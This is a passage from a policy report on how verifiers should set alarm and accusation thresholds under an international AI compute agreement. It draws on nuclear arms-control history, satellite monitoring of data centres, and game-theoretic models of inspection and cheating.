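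The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, reported in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear programme. It also concluded that Saddam Hussein hoped to resume some weapons work once sanctions ended, and that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still have such weapons. Iraq had obstructed inspectors for years, so it was partly responsible for the suspicion. But the inspectors were making progress when the war started, and a few more months of inspections would have done far less harm than the invasion, which led to well over 100,000 deaths.

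### Who pays for a false accusation

The accuser bears only some of the costs.

| Cost | Who bears it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lost credibility | The accuser, and anyone its later warnings could protect | China used the Yinhe to dismiss the missile claim |
| Lost access | Everyone who relies on the inspections | If the Agreed Framework had collapsed over Kumchang-ri, the monitoring at Yongbyon would probably have ended too |
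| Retaliation | Mainly the accuser | China demanded an apology and damages |
| Exposed secrets | The accused, and sometimes the accuser's sources | Americans measured and filmed tunnels that North Korea said had a national security purpose |
| Military action | Civilians and soldiers on both sides | The invasion of Iraq |

False accusations can damage a government's credibility for years. In August 2013, after a chemical attack in Syria, the British government asked Parliament to support military action in principle. Parliament refused, partly because many members remembered the false claims about Iraq. Some members had other reasons to oppose military action, so those claims may not have decided the vote, but they made the government's warning harder to believe. The following month, UN inspectors confirmed that the attack had used sarin, a nerve gas.

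Explaining an accusation can also expose the accuser's secrets. Hua claimed that China learned about the planned chemical shipment by intercepting an American agent's report. Whether or not this is true, a government that wants its accusation believed has to reveal something about its sources, which may help the next violator hide.

Most of these harms are smaller if the accuser first asks about the suspicion privately. The best-known false alarms probably did more harm than the average one, because governments have little reason to publicise suspicions that they resolved quietly.

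### The cost of holding back

North Korea also shows what can happen when a government waits. By the late 1990s, American officials had some signs that North Korea was interested in enriching uranium, which would give it a second way to make material for bombs. In March 2000, President Clinton declined to certify to Congress that North Korea was not seeking the ability to enrich uranium, but he used a waiver to continue fuel oil shipments. The evidence was still fragmentary, and the freeze at Yongbyon was working.

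In October 2002, an American delegation confronted North Korea with stronger intelligence about a uranium enrichment programme. *North Korea Admits Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Kerr, 2002) reports that a senior North Korean official admitted the programme existed. North Korea later denied that he had said so, but in 2010 it showed American visitors a plant with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri had been good evidence about that site but very poor evidence about the rest of the country.

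Waiting gave North Korea at least two and a half years to continue its secret work, but we don't know whether acting sooner would have stopped it. After the confrontation, the United States and its partners suspended fuel oil deliveries. North Korea then expelled the inspectors and restarted Yongbyon, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. Perry had warned in 1999 that unfreezing Yongbyon was North Korea's "quickest and surest path" to nuclear weapons. An accusation in 2000 might have slowed the uranium programme, or it might only have ended the plutonium freeze two years earlier. The harm from a missed violation therefore depends on what the verifier could have achieved by acting on it, which is still disputed in North Korea's case.

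### Suspected data centres

An AI agreement could lead to similar disputes about large buildings. A satellite might photograph a data centre that does not match what its owner has announced, or an undeclared building that looks like a data centre. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined how much such photographs can show, using sites in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and Memphis, Tennessee.

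Khazna announced in October 2024 that the Ajman data centre it was building would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025, the company said the "steel structures" were complete. But a photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the visible steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna had meanwhile changed its schedule and expected to finish the first phase in December 2026.

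This mismatch is weak evidence of concealment. Construction projects run late, companies like to announce good news early, and Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna also claimed to have built more than it had, while a company hiding computing capacity would claim to have built less. Even if we assume, in the accuser's favor, that 60% of honest projects and 70% of deceptive ones fail to match their announcements, a mismatch would raise the chance of deception from 1 in 200 to only about 1 in 170.

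Honest projects can also begin construction before they are announced, though this seems more suspicious. Photographs from May 2024 showed two fenced construction yards at the Ajman site, five months before Khazna announced the project. The same photographs would be stronger evidence of a violation under an agreement that required operators to declare sites before starting work.

According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data centre in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints, and a satellite photograph from October showed 12. The discrepancy was much stronger evidence than the mismatch at Ajman, because the permit limited something that anyone could count from above. A treaty could similarly require operators to declare how many substations, generators and cooling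 units each site has. But the extra turbines showed only that xAI had broken the terms of its permit, not that it was hiding chips.

Satellite photographs reveal much less about computing capacity. The research group Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power use from its visible cooling equipment. For Colossus, its estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300 megawatts for about 200,000 chips, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip including cooling. At the top of Epoch's range, the site could be running more than 130,000 undeclared chips. The 5,000-chip training run from the earlier example would need only 7.5 megawatts, far less than the uncertainty in these estimates, so it could easily go undetected.

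FAS also considers satellite photographs poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. A large data hall can look like a warehouse, and a nearby substation may belong to somebody else. Smaller data centres may be inside ordinary commercial buildings. If a verifier searched a whole country for undeclared sites, most of the buildings it flagged would probably be false alarms. Thermal cameras might help, because a working data centre gives off much more heat than a warehouse, but so does an ordinary cloud data centre.

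Before an inspection, a verifier should decide what would count as evidence of innocence. An operator could remove chips before the inspectors arrived, so an empty hall would not satisfy a suspicious rival, just as the search of the Yinhe did not satisfy some American officials. Substations and large cooling systems are much harder to remove unnoticed. If a building has power and cooling for only 2 megawatts, it could not have hosted the 5,000-chip run. If the building is unfinished, the owner could install chips later, so the inspectors will need the right to return, as the Americans did at Kumchang-ri.

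As in nuclear accounting, the verifier can start by asking for an explanation. The operator might provide building plans, electricity contracts or delivery records, which would reveal less than a tour of the data halls. The verifier could check whether the documents were accurate by comparing them with satellite photographs and the electricity company's records. For the discrepancy at Ajman, a sensible first step would be to ask Khazna what it meant by "steel structures".

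## Setting the threshold for an AI agreement

An agreement on AI needs more than one alarm threshold. A verifier can ask an operator a confidential question on weak evidence and inspect a site on somewhat stronger evidence, but a public accusation should require much stronger evidence. How strong the evidence must be also depends on how often operators cheat. That rate depends in turn on the threshold, because a threshold that lets most violations pass gives operators a reason to cheat.

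### Comparing the evidence

The monitoring methods differ most in how much anyone knows about compliant cases.

| Signal | Common look-alikes | Known false-alarm rate | Data on compliant cases | Checking an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle in a facility's power draw | Bulk inference, permitted fine-tuning, power equipment | 1% per five-minute window, in simulations | Simulated only | Request for logs, then access to the site |
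| Counters on each chip | Prompt processing, other heavy calculation | 3.06% per 30-second window | 537 permitted runs in tests | Request for logs, then access to the site |
| Cloud records of possible split runs | Large chatbots, backups, permitted training at several sites | Nobody has measured it | None | Inspection that may expose trade secrets |
| Recomputed reply that differs from the record | Unrecorded software updates, chip faults | Nobody has measured it in normal operation | Controlled tests | Another recomputation, then an investigation |
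| Seismic estimate of a test's yield | Permitted tests just below the limit | 26% per 120-kiloton test, if the method has a factor-of-2 uncertainty and no bias | Good in Nevada, poor in Kazakhstan before 1988 | Consultations, then measurements on site |
| Gap in a nuclear plant's accounts | Measurement error, powder stuck in equipment | Set in advance, for example at 1% per yearly balance | Known measurement errors for each type of plant | From a new measurement to a $100 million shutdown |
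| Intelligence about a suspect ship or building | Cancelled shipments, ordinary military construction | Unknown | Almost none | Search, often after months of diplomacy |

The false-alarm rates have different units, so a smaller figure does not mean fewer false alarms. Nuclear accounting is the only case where the verifier chooses the rate in advance from measurement errors at working plants, and even that rate doesn't account for powder stuck in glove boxes.

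Nobody knows the AI methods' false-alarm rate at real sites, which limits what an alarm could justify in an agreement's first years. Suppose a verifier catches 95% of violations and, before making an accusation, wants to show that an alarm is at least 100 times as likely under violation as under compliance. Its false-alarm rate must then be below 0.95% per facility-year. By the formula behind the rule of three, showing this would take about 315 facility-years at compliant sites without a false alarm, or a little over three years at 100 sites. A ratio of 10 could justify an inspection, and showing it would take only about 30 facility-years, or four months at the same 100 sites.

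### A threshold for each response

The expected-cost rule from the start of the report can apply to each response separately. To justify a response, the likelihood ratio must exceed the odds against a violation multiplied by the cost of a false alarm relative to that of a miss. The cost ratios below are illustrative.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Probability of a violation needed | Likelihood ratio needed at a 0.5% base rate | At a 0.05% base rate |
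|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential query | 1:100 | 1% | 2 | 20 |
| Inspection | 1:20 | 5% | 10 | 100 |
| Public accusation | 1:2 | 33% | 100 | 1,000 |

An alarm from the chip counters has a likelihood ratio of about 32, if we assume the error rates for one window apply to a whole site. That would justify an inspection at the higher base rate but only a query at the lower one.

A verifier that made accusations when it was exactly 33% sure of a violation would be wrong two times out of three, which few governments would accept. The threshold is this low because the 1:2 ratio is based on a choice between accusing and doing nothing, but the verifier could usually inspect first. If an inspection would expose 90% of violations in time, postponing the accusation does only a tenth as much harm as missing the violation completely. A false accusation is then five times as bad as the delay, so the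 verifier should be at least 83% sure before it skips the inspection. At a base rate of 0.5%, this requires a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. A likelihood ratio of 100 is a sensible threshold only if the verifier cannot inspect or would arrive too late.

Each response also produces new evidence. A chip-counter alarm raises the probability of a violation from 0.5% to 14%. Suppose the verifier then asks for logs, and 90% of honest operators but only 20% of cheats can explain the alarm convincingly. A convincing answer lowers the probability to about 3.5%, which is below the threshold for an inspection. Cheats are eight times as likely as honest operators to give an unconvincing answer, so such an answer raises the probability to about 56%.

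An operator might refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that states could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The second option seems better, because an honest operator may refuse to protect its secrets. The other parties could then respond to the refusal without claiming to know what happened at the site.

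The sequence has to be fast. Daley points out that if a regime detects a prohibited run only after the model has been trained and copied, it provides information rather than a warning. He wants a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as enhanced inspection or the suspension of reciprocal market access. For the 58-day run on 5,000 chips, a month for the query and another to arrange the inspection would use up all the available time. If the operator had five days to answer and ten to admit inspectors, the inspectors could arrive in the third week after an early alarm.

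### What a second signal adds

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, also recommends combining imperfect tools. The gain is large if the tools make independent mistakes. A power-meter alarm with 96% detection and 1% false alarms has a likelihood ratio of 96. Multiplying this by the chip counters' ratio of 32 gives about 3,100, so alarms from both tools raise the probability of a violation from 0.5% to 94%.

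But a repetitive inference job could easily set off both alarms. The table shows what happens if some compliant sites run such a job while each instrument's total false-alarm rate stays the same.

| Compliant sites with a job that trips both | Compliant sites where both raise an alarm | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 3,100 | 94% |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 750 | 79% |
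| 0.5% | 0.51% | 185 | 48% |
| 1% | 1% | 95 | 32% |

In the last row, every job that causes a false alarm from the power meter also trips the counters. The counters therefore add no evidence, because the power meter alone would raise the probability to 32%. One such job in a thousand compliant sites would cut the combined likelihood ratio by three quarters. Measuring how common these jobs are would require data from thousands of compliant sites.

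A less accurate instrument can therefore be the better second signal. Suppose staff interviews produce a suspicious result ten times as often at violating sites as at compliant ones, and the type of workload does not affect them. If the power meter and the interviews both flagged a site, the probability of a violation would be 83%, compared with 32% for the power meter and the more accurate chip counters in the worst case.

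If the power meter raises an alarm but the counters do not, the probability of a violation falls back to about 0.5%, assuming that the instruments' errors are independent and nobody has tampered with the counters. An operator who can forge the counters' readings would keep them from raising an alarm, so the verifier should discount reassuring evidence from any instrument that the operator controls.

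### How the threshold changes the base rate

So far the base rate has been a fixed number, but operators decide whether to cheat and can take the threshold into account. Suppose an operator values an undetected secret run at 10 and complying undisturbed at 6. If it cheats and is accused, it gets 2, because it keeps some benefit from the run. If it complies and is accused anyway, it gets 0. With detection rate D and false-alarm rate F, the operator expects

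from complying: 6 × (1 − F)

from cheating: 10 × (1 − D) + 2 × D

It complies if the first amount is larger, which simplifies to

D > 0.5 + 0.75 × F

In the earlier bell-curve model, a verifier with two months of data and a 2% false-alarm rate detects 29% of violations, so this operator would cheat. It complies if the false-alarm rate is between about 9% and 62%. Above that range it cheats, because it expects to be accused whether or not it does, and would rather have the AI model. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) found the same pattern in a model of a nuclear-test limit, where a party might cheat because the threshold was too high or too low.

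Weissenberger also allowed for parties that always comply and parties that always cheat, where the verifier doesn't know which kind it faces. For example, out of 1,000 operators, 2 might always cheat, 20 might cheat unless the threshold deters them, and the rest might always comply.

| False-alarm rate | Operators that cheat | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
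| 2% | 22 | 6.4 | 15.6 | 20 | 25% |
| 10% | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 1.2% |

With the lower threshold, almost every alarm is false, and the verifier catches fewer violations than before. But 20 fewer operators cheat, with 80 more false alarms. This trade-off is good if an alarm leads only to a query and very bad if it leads to an accusation. A verifier that judged its threshold by precision, or by the number of violations it caught, would wrongly choose the higher threshold.

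Monitoring can also discourage cheating by reducing what a violator gains from it. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* therefore counts the effect of inspections on the evader's gain as well as on the chance of detection. In an AI agreement, for example, a violator that must use much more compute to disguise its run from a power meter gains less even if it is never detected.

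### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration wanted verification systems that would produce as little ambiguous evidence as possible. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, argued that this was the wrong goal. In his model, one government knows how much it would gain from cheating and decides whether to cheat. The other knows only the range of possible gains, sees a test result of "guilty" or "innocent", and decides whether to accuse. Each government chooses its best strategy given the other's. O'Neill used this model to compare two tests.

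| | Original test | Improved test |
|---|---|---|
| "Guilty" result after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| "Guilty" result after compliance | 20% | 10% |
| Chance of cheating | 53% | 12% |
| Chance of cheating, given a "guilty" result | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating, given an "innocent" result | 50% | 3% |

The improved test raises the likelihood ratio of a "guilty" result about fivefold, from 1.5 to 7.6. But the other side knows the test is better and cheats less, so the odds of cheating before the test fall to about a ninth of what they were. A "guilty" result therefore leaves more doubt than before, even though the improved test prevents most of the cheating.

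The 50% figure follows from the incentives. In O'Neill's example, an accusation is worthwhile only if a violation is more likely than not. If the observer accused after every "guilty" result from the improved test, no government would find cheating worthwhile. Every "guilty" result would then be a false alarm, and the observer would do better to ignore them. If it ignored them, cheating would become worthwhile again. The strategies are stable only when the observer accuses after about 62% of "guilty" results and the other side cheats just often enough that half of those results are correct.

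A better test can lead to slightly more cheating. In a second example, O'Neill cut the share of compliant cases with a "guilty" result from 20% to 10%, while detection rose only from 44% to 46%. Caution now let the observer avoid many false accusations, so it falsely accused 10% of compliant parties instead of 24%. The chance of cheating rose from 12.5% to 14.3%, but both governments preferred the new test.

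*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman, 1989) analyses agreements that have no outside enforcer and finds that, paradoxically, the better the verification technology, the less often the parties will use it. A simple inspection game shows how this can happen. Suppose an operator gains 1 if its cheating goes undetected and loses 9 if it is caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 10%. To reach that level, the verifier must inspect 20% of the time if an inspection finds half of all violations, but only 10.5% of the time if it finds 95%.

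The verifier also has to find inspections worthwhile. Suppose each one costs 1 and catching a violation is worth 100. If nobody cheats, the verifier saves money by not inspecting, so operators start to cheat. The two sides balance when a violation is just likely enough to justify an inspection, which is 2% of the time for the weaker inspection and about 1% for the better one. In this game, a higher penalty for cheating reduces the number of inspections but not the amount of cheating, because the verifier responds by inspecting less. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating, so the parties to an AI agreement have good reason to invest in ways to check a site without exposing its secrets.

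### Punishing parties that complied

Usually no court can punish a state that violates an agreement with a rival, so the main penalty is that the other side stops complying too. Economists have studied the same problem in cartels, whose members agree to keep prices high by limiting production. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models firms that can see the market price but not one another's output. The price may fall because a firm has produced too much or because demand is weak. In the model, when the price falls below a certain trigger, every firm abandons the agreement for a fixed period and then resumes it.

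If the trigger and the length of the price war are set correctly, no firm gains by cheating. Price wars still happen because demand is sometimes weak. Each firm knows that the others haven't cheated, but they all carry out the punishment because cheating would be profitable if they didn't.

We can apply this to two states that suspend an AI agreement for T years after an alarm. Suppose the agreement is worth 1 a year to each state while it is in force and nothing while it is suspended. If each year in force has a probability F of a false alarm, the average benefit per year is 1 / (1 + F × T). Cheating for a year brings a gain g and raises the chance of an alarm from F to D. If the states care equally about all future years, the suspension deters cheating when

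(D − F) × T / (1 + F × T) > g

In this example, g is 2, so a successful secret run is worth two years of the agreement. The yearly decision uses the two-month detection rates from the bell-curve model.

| False-alarm rate (per year) | Detection rate | Suspension needed | Time suspended although nobody cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 14% | 16 years | 7% |
| 2% | 29% | 9 years | 15% |
| 10% | 59% | 7 years | 41% |

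A high threshold with a long suspension preserves more of an agreement's benefits than a low threshold with a shorter suspension. The economist David Pearce made this point about cartels in a passage quoted in *Green Porter model and APS1986* (2010). Firms that punish a wider range of outcomes more mildly generally lose efficiency, because the wider range distinguishes good behaviour from bad less well.

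This is compatible with graduated responses, because the firms in the model cannot investigate a low price. A confidential query puts little burden on a compliant operator and helps the verifier distinguish it from a cheat. Cartel theory is a reason to avoid mild sanctions on weak evidence, such as restricting a country's chip imports a little after every alarm, but not a reason to avoid asking questions.

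A 16-year suspension would probably end the agreement permanently, and even short suspensions may last longer than planned. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports laboratory tests of the theory in which permanent price wars described participants' behaviour better than temporary ones. Governments may be more patient than participants in an experiment, but they also face domestic opponents of resuming an agreement.

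The right threshold also depends on the number of sites. If the agreement covers 100 data centres and each has a 2% chance of a false alarm per year, there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm each year. If every alarm suspended the agreement for just over two years, it would be suspended about two thirds of the time. A response that affects the whole agreement therefore needs a much higher threshold than one that affects a single site.

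### Do catastrophic stakes justify many false alarms?

If a secret training run could cause a catastrophe, it might be worth accepting many false alarms to avoid missing such a run. At a base rate of 0.5%, the expected-cost rule puts the required likelihood ratio below 1 if a miss is more than 199 times as bad as a false alarm. The verifier should then act even when the instrument's reading slightly favours innocence, so it would hardly need the instrument. It should instead inspect every site on a regular schedule, as nuclear inspectors already do at many plants, so that no operator has to be singled out as a suspect.

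The usual reply is that false accusations destroy trust and access. Part of that damage is as large as the catastrophe itself, because an agreement that collapses can no longer prevent violations. Measured in missed violations, the cost of a mistaken response is at least

chance that it ends the agreement × number of violations the agreement would otherwise have prevented

Suppose the agreement would prevent ten violations over its remaining life. If a false accusation has a 5% chance of ending the agreement, its expected harm is half that of a missed violation, which is the 1:2 ratio used earlier. A 0.5% chance gives the 1:20 ratio for an inspection, and a 0.1% chance gives the 1:100 ratio for a query. These ratios would stay the same if each violation were a thousand times more harmful, because the harm of a miss and the harm of losing the agreement would grow by the same factor.

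The argument from catastrophe is stronger if the first missed violation would be irreversible. Losing the agreement could then do at most as much harm as one catastrophe, so the expected harm from an accusation with a 5% chance of ending it would be at most a twentieth of the harm from a miss. The required likelihood ratio would fall from 100 to 10. Even then, the verifier should accuse without inspecting only if the accusation could stop the run and an inspection could not, so high stakes justify fast inspections much more than they justify accusations on weak evidence.

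Governments argued about similar questions during the Cold War. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the US arms control agency called verification "the critical element" of arms control, while an authoritative Soviet statement opposed "carrying it to absurd lengths". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* complained that the relaxed standards of the 1970s rested partly on the assumption that the mere possibility of detection would deter violations. That complaint was fair, because in the example above a 29% chance of detection does not deter violations. But a stricter standard creates risks for the party under inspection, and strong demands for access can prevent an agreement.

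Daley applies to AI the idea, from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), that access which reassures one state may expose the other's vulnerabilities. Records that show whether a training run stayed below the limit could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its chips. The inspected state might therefore restrict access, which would leave more doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement could use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, making the inspected state still more worried about spying. Better analysis of the data may not help, because it can also extract more secrets. Frequent false alarms would speed up this cycle, since each one gives the verifier a reason to ask for more access.

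### Public or secret thresholds

A published threshold deters violations better than a secret one if it is low enough. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) uses the term "leadership" for this approach, in which the inspector announces a strategy, commits to it, and lets the other side respond. Publishing the threshold also lets an accused operator check that the verifier treated it like everyone else. If the threshold were secret, a verifier could lower it for a rival and raise it for an ally.

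Operators may stay just below the alarm threshold. How much this helps them depends on the monitoring method. In the sampled audit, it would help very little, because an operator that stayed below the threshold could not divert enough chips for a large training run. A published list of the power frequencies that the verifier ignores would help a cheating operator much more.

The parties could publish the error rates and the response to each level of evidence, while keeping secret which records, sites and times the verifier will check. They may also need to keep some of the analysis secret. For tests of how well monitoring works, Daley suggests a jointly trusted panel that keeps sensitive methods confidential but releases its conclusions and uncertainty ranges. Other governments would have to trust the panel, but they would at least know how often it expected to be wrong.

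### Fixed rules or political judgement

An announced threshold deters only if operators believe the verifier will act on it. In the earlier example with 1,000 operators, the 10% false-alarm rate deterred all but two. Once they comply, a site that barely crosses the threshold has only about a 0.4% chance of being in violation. The verifier will be tempted to ignore the alarm, and operators who foresee this will cheat again. O'Neill noted the same problem with models in which a government commits to a threshold in advance. The government would sometimes have to accuse a party it believed to be innocent, and he doubted that a sensible government would do so unless something forced it to.

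A treaty can give queries and inspections this force by making them automatic. Nobody then has to decide that a particular state deserves suspicion, and an inspection is less insulting when every party knows that the rule will sometimes select innocent sites. Automatic accusations would be foolish, because they would require a government to accuse a party that was probably innocent.

Discretion also lets people use evidence that no rule anticipated, such as the offshore location of the Kara Sea event. Some analysts gave that location too little weight, but a rule based only on resemblance to past explosions would have ignored it. Judgement works better when several people with different interests have to agree. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring multiple parties to approve any enforcement action, mainly because some verification technology could also be used to shut chips down. The same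 requirement would also make sense for public accusations, although a state with allies among those parties might then block a justified accusation.

A fixed threshold cannot resolve disagreements about what a rule means. O'Neill classified twelve Soviet violations or likely violations that the Reagan administration alleged in 1987. Six of the disputes were mainly about facts, but four depended at least partly on the wording of a treaty, such as what counted as "rapid" reloading of a missile launcher. An AI agreement could face the same problem if it did not specify whether several rounds of fine-tuning count as one training run. Negotiators have to settle that in the text because it is not something an instrument can measure.

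The parties also have to decide how much undetected cheating they can tolerate. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Technical evidence limits the choices but does not determine how large a run the regime must detect, how quickly, or with what probability. In the bell-curve model, a verifier with two months of data and a 1% false-alarm rate per test would catch only 20% of violations. To catch 95%, it would have to flag 56% of compliant sites. The parties could pay for a better instrument, accept many more inspections, or tolerate some undetected runs of this size, and reasonable governments could disagree about which is best.

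Opponents of an agreement can treat every remaining way to cheat as proof that verification is inadequate. Daley therefore wants the parties to test possible verification methods together before their negotiating positions harden. Scientists from many countries did this for the nuclear-test ban over two decades, and many of their ideas later became part of the treaty's monitoring system. AI is changing too quickly for that timetable, so he recommends short cycles of tests that governments can revise, perhaps starting with national or unofficial exercises.
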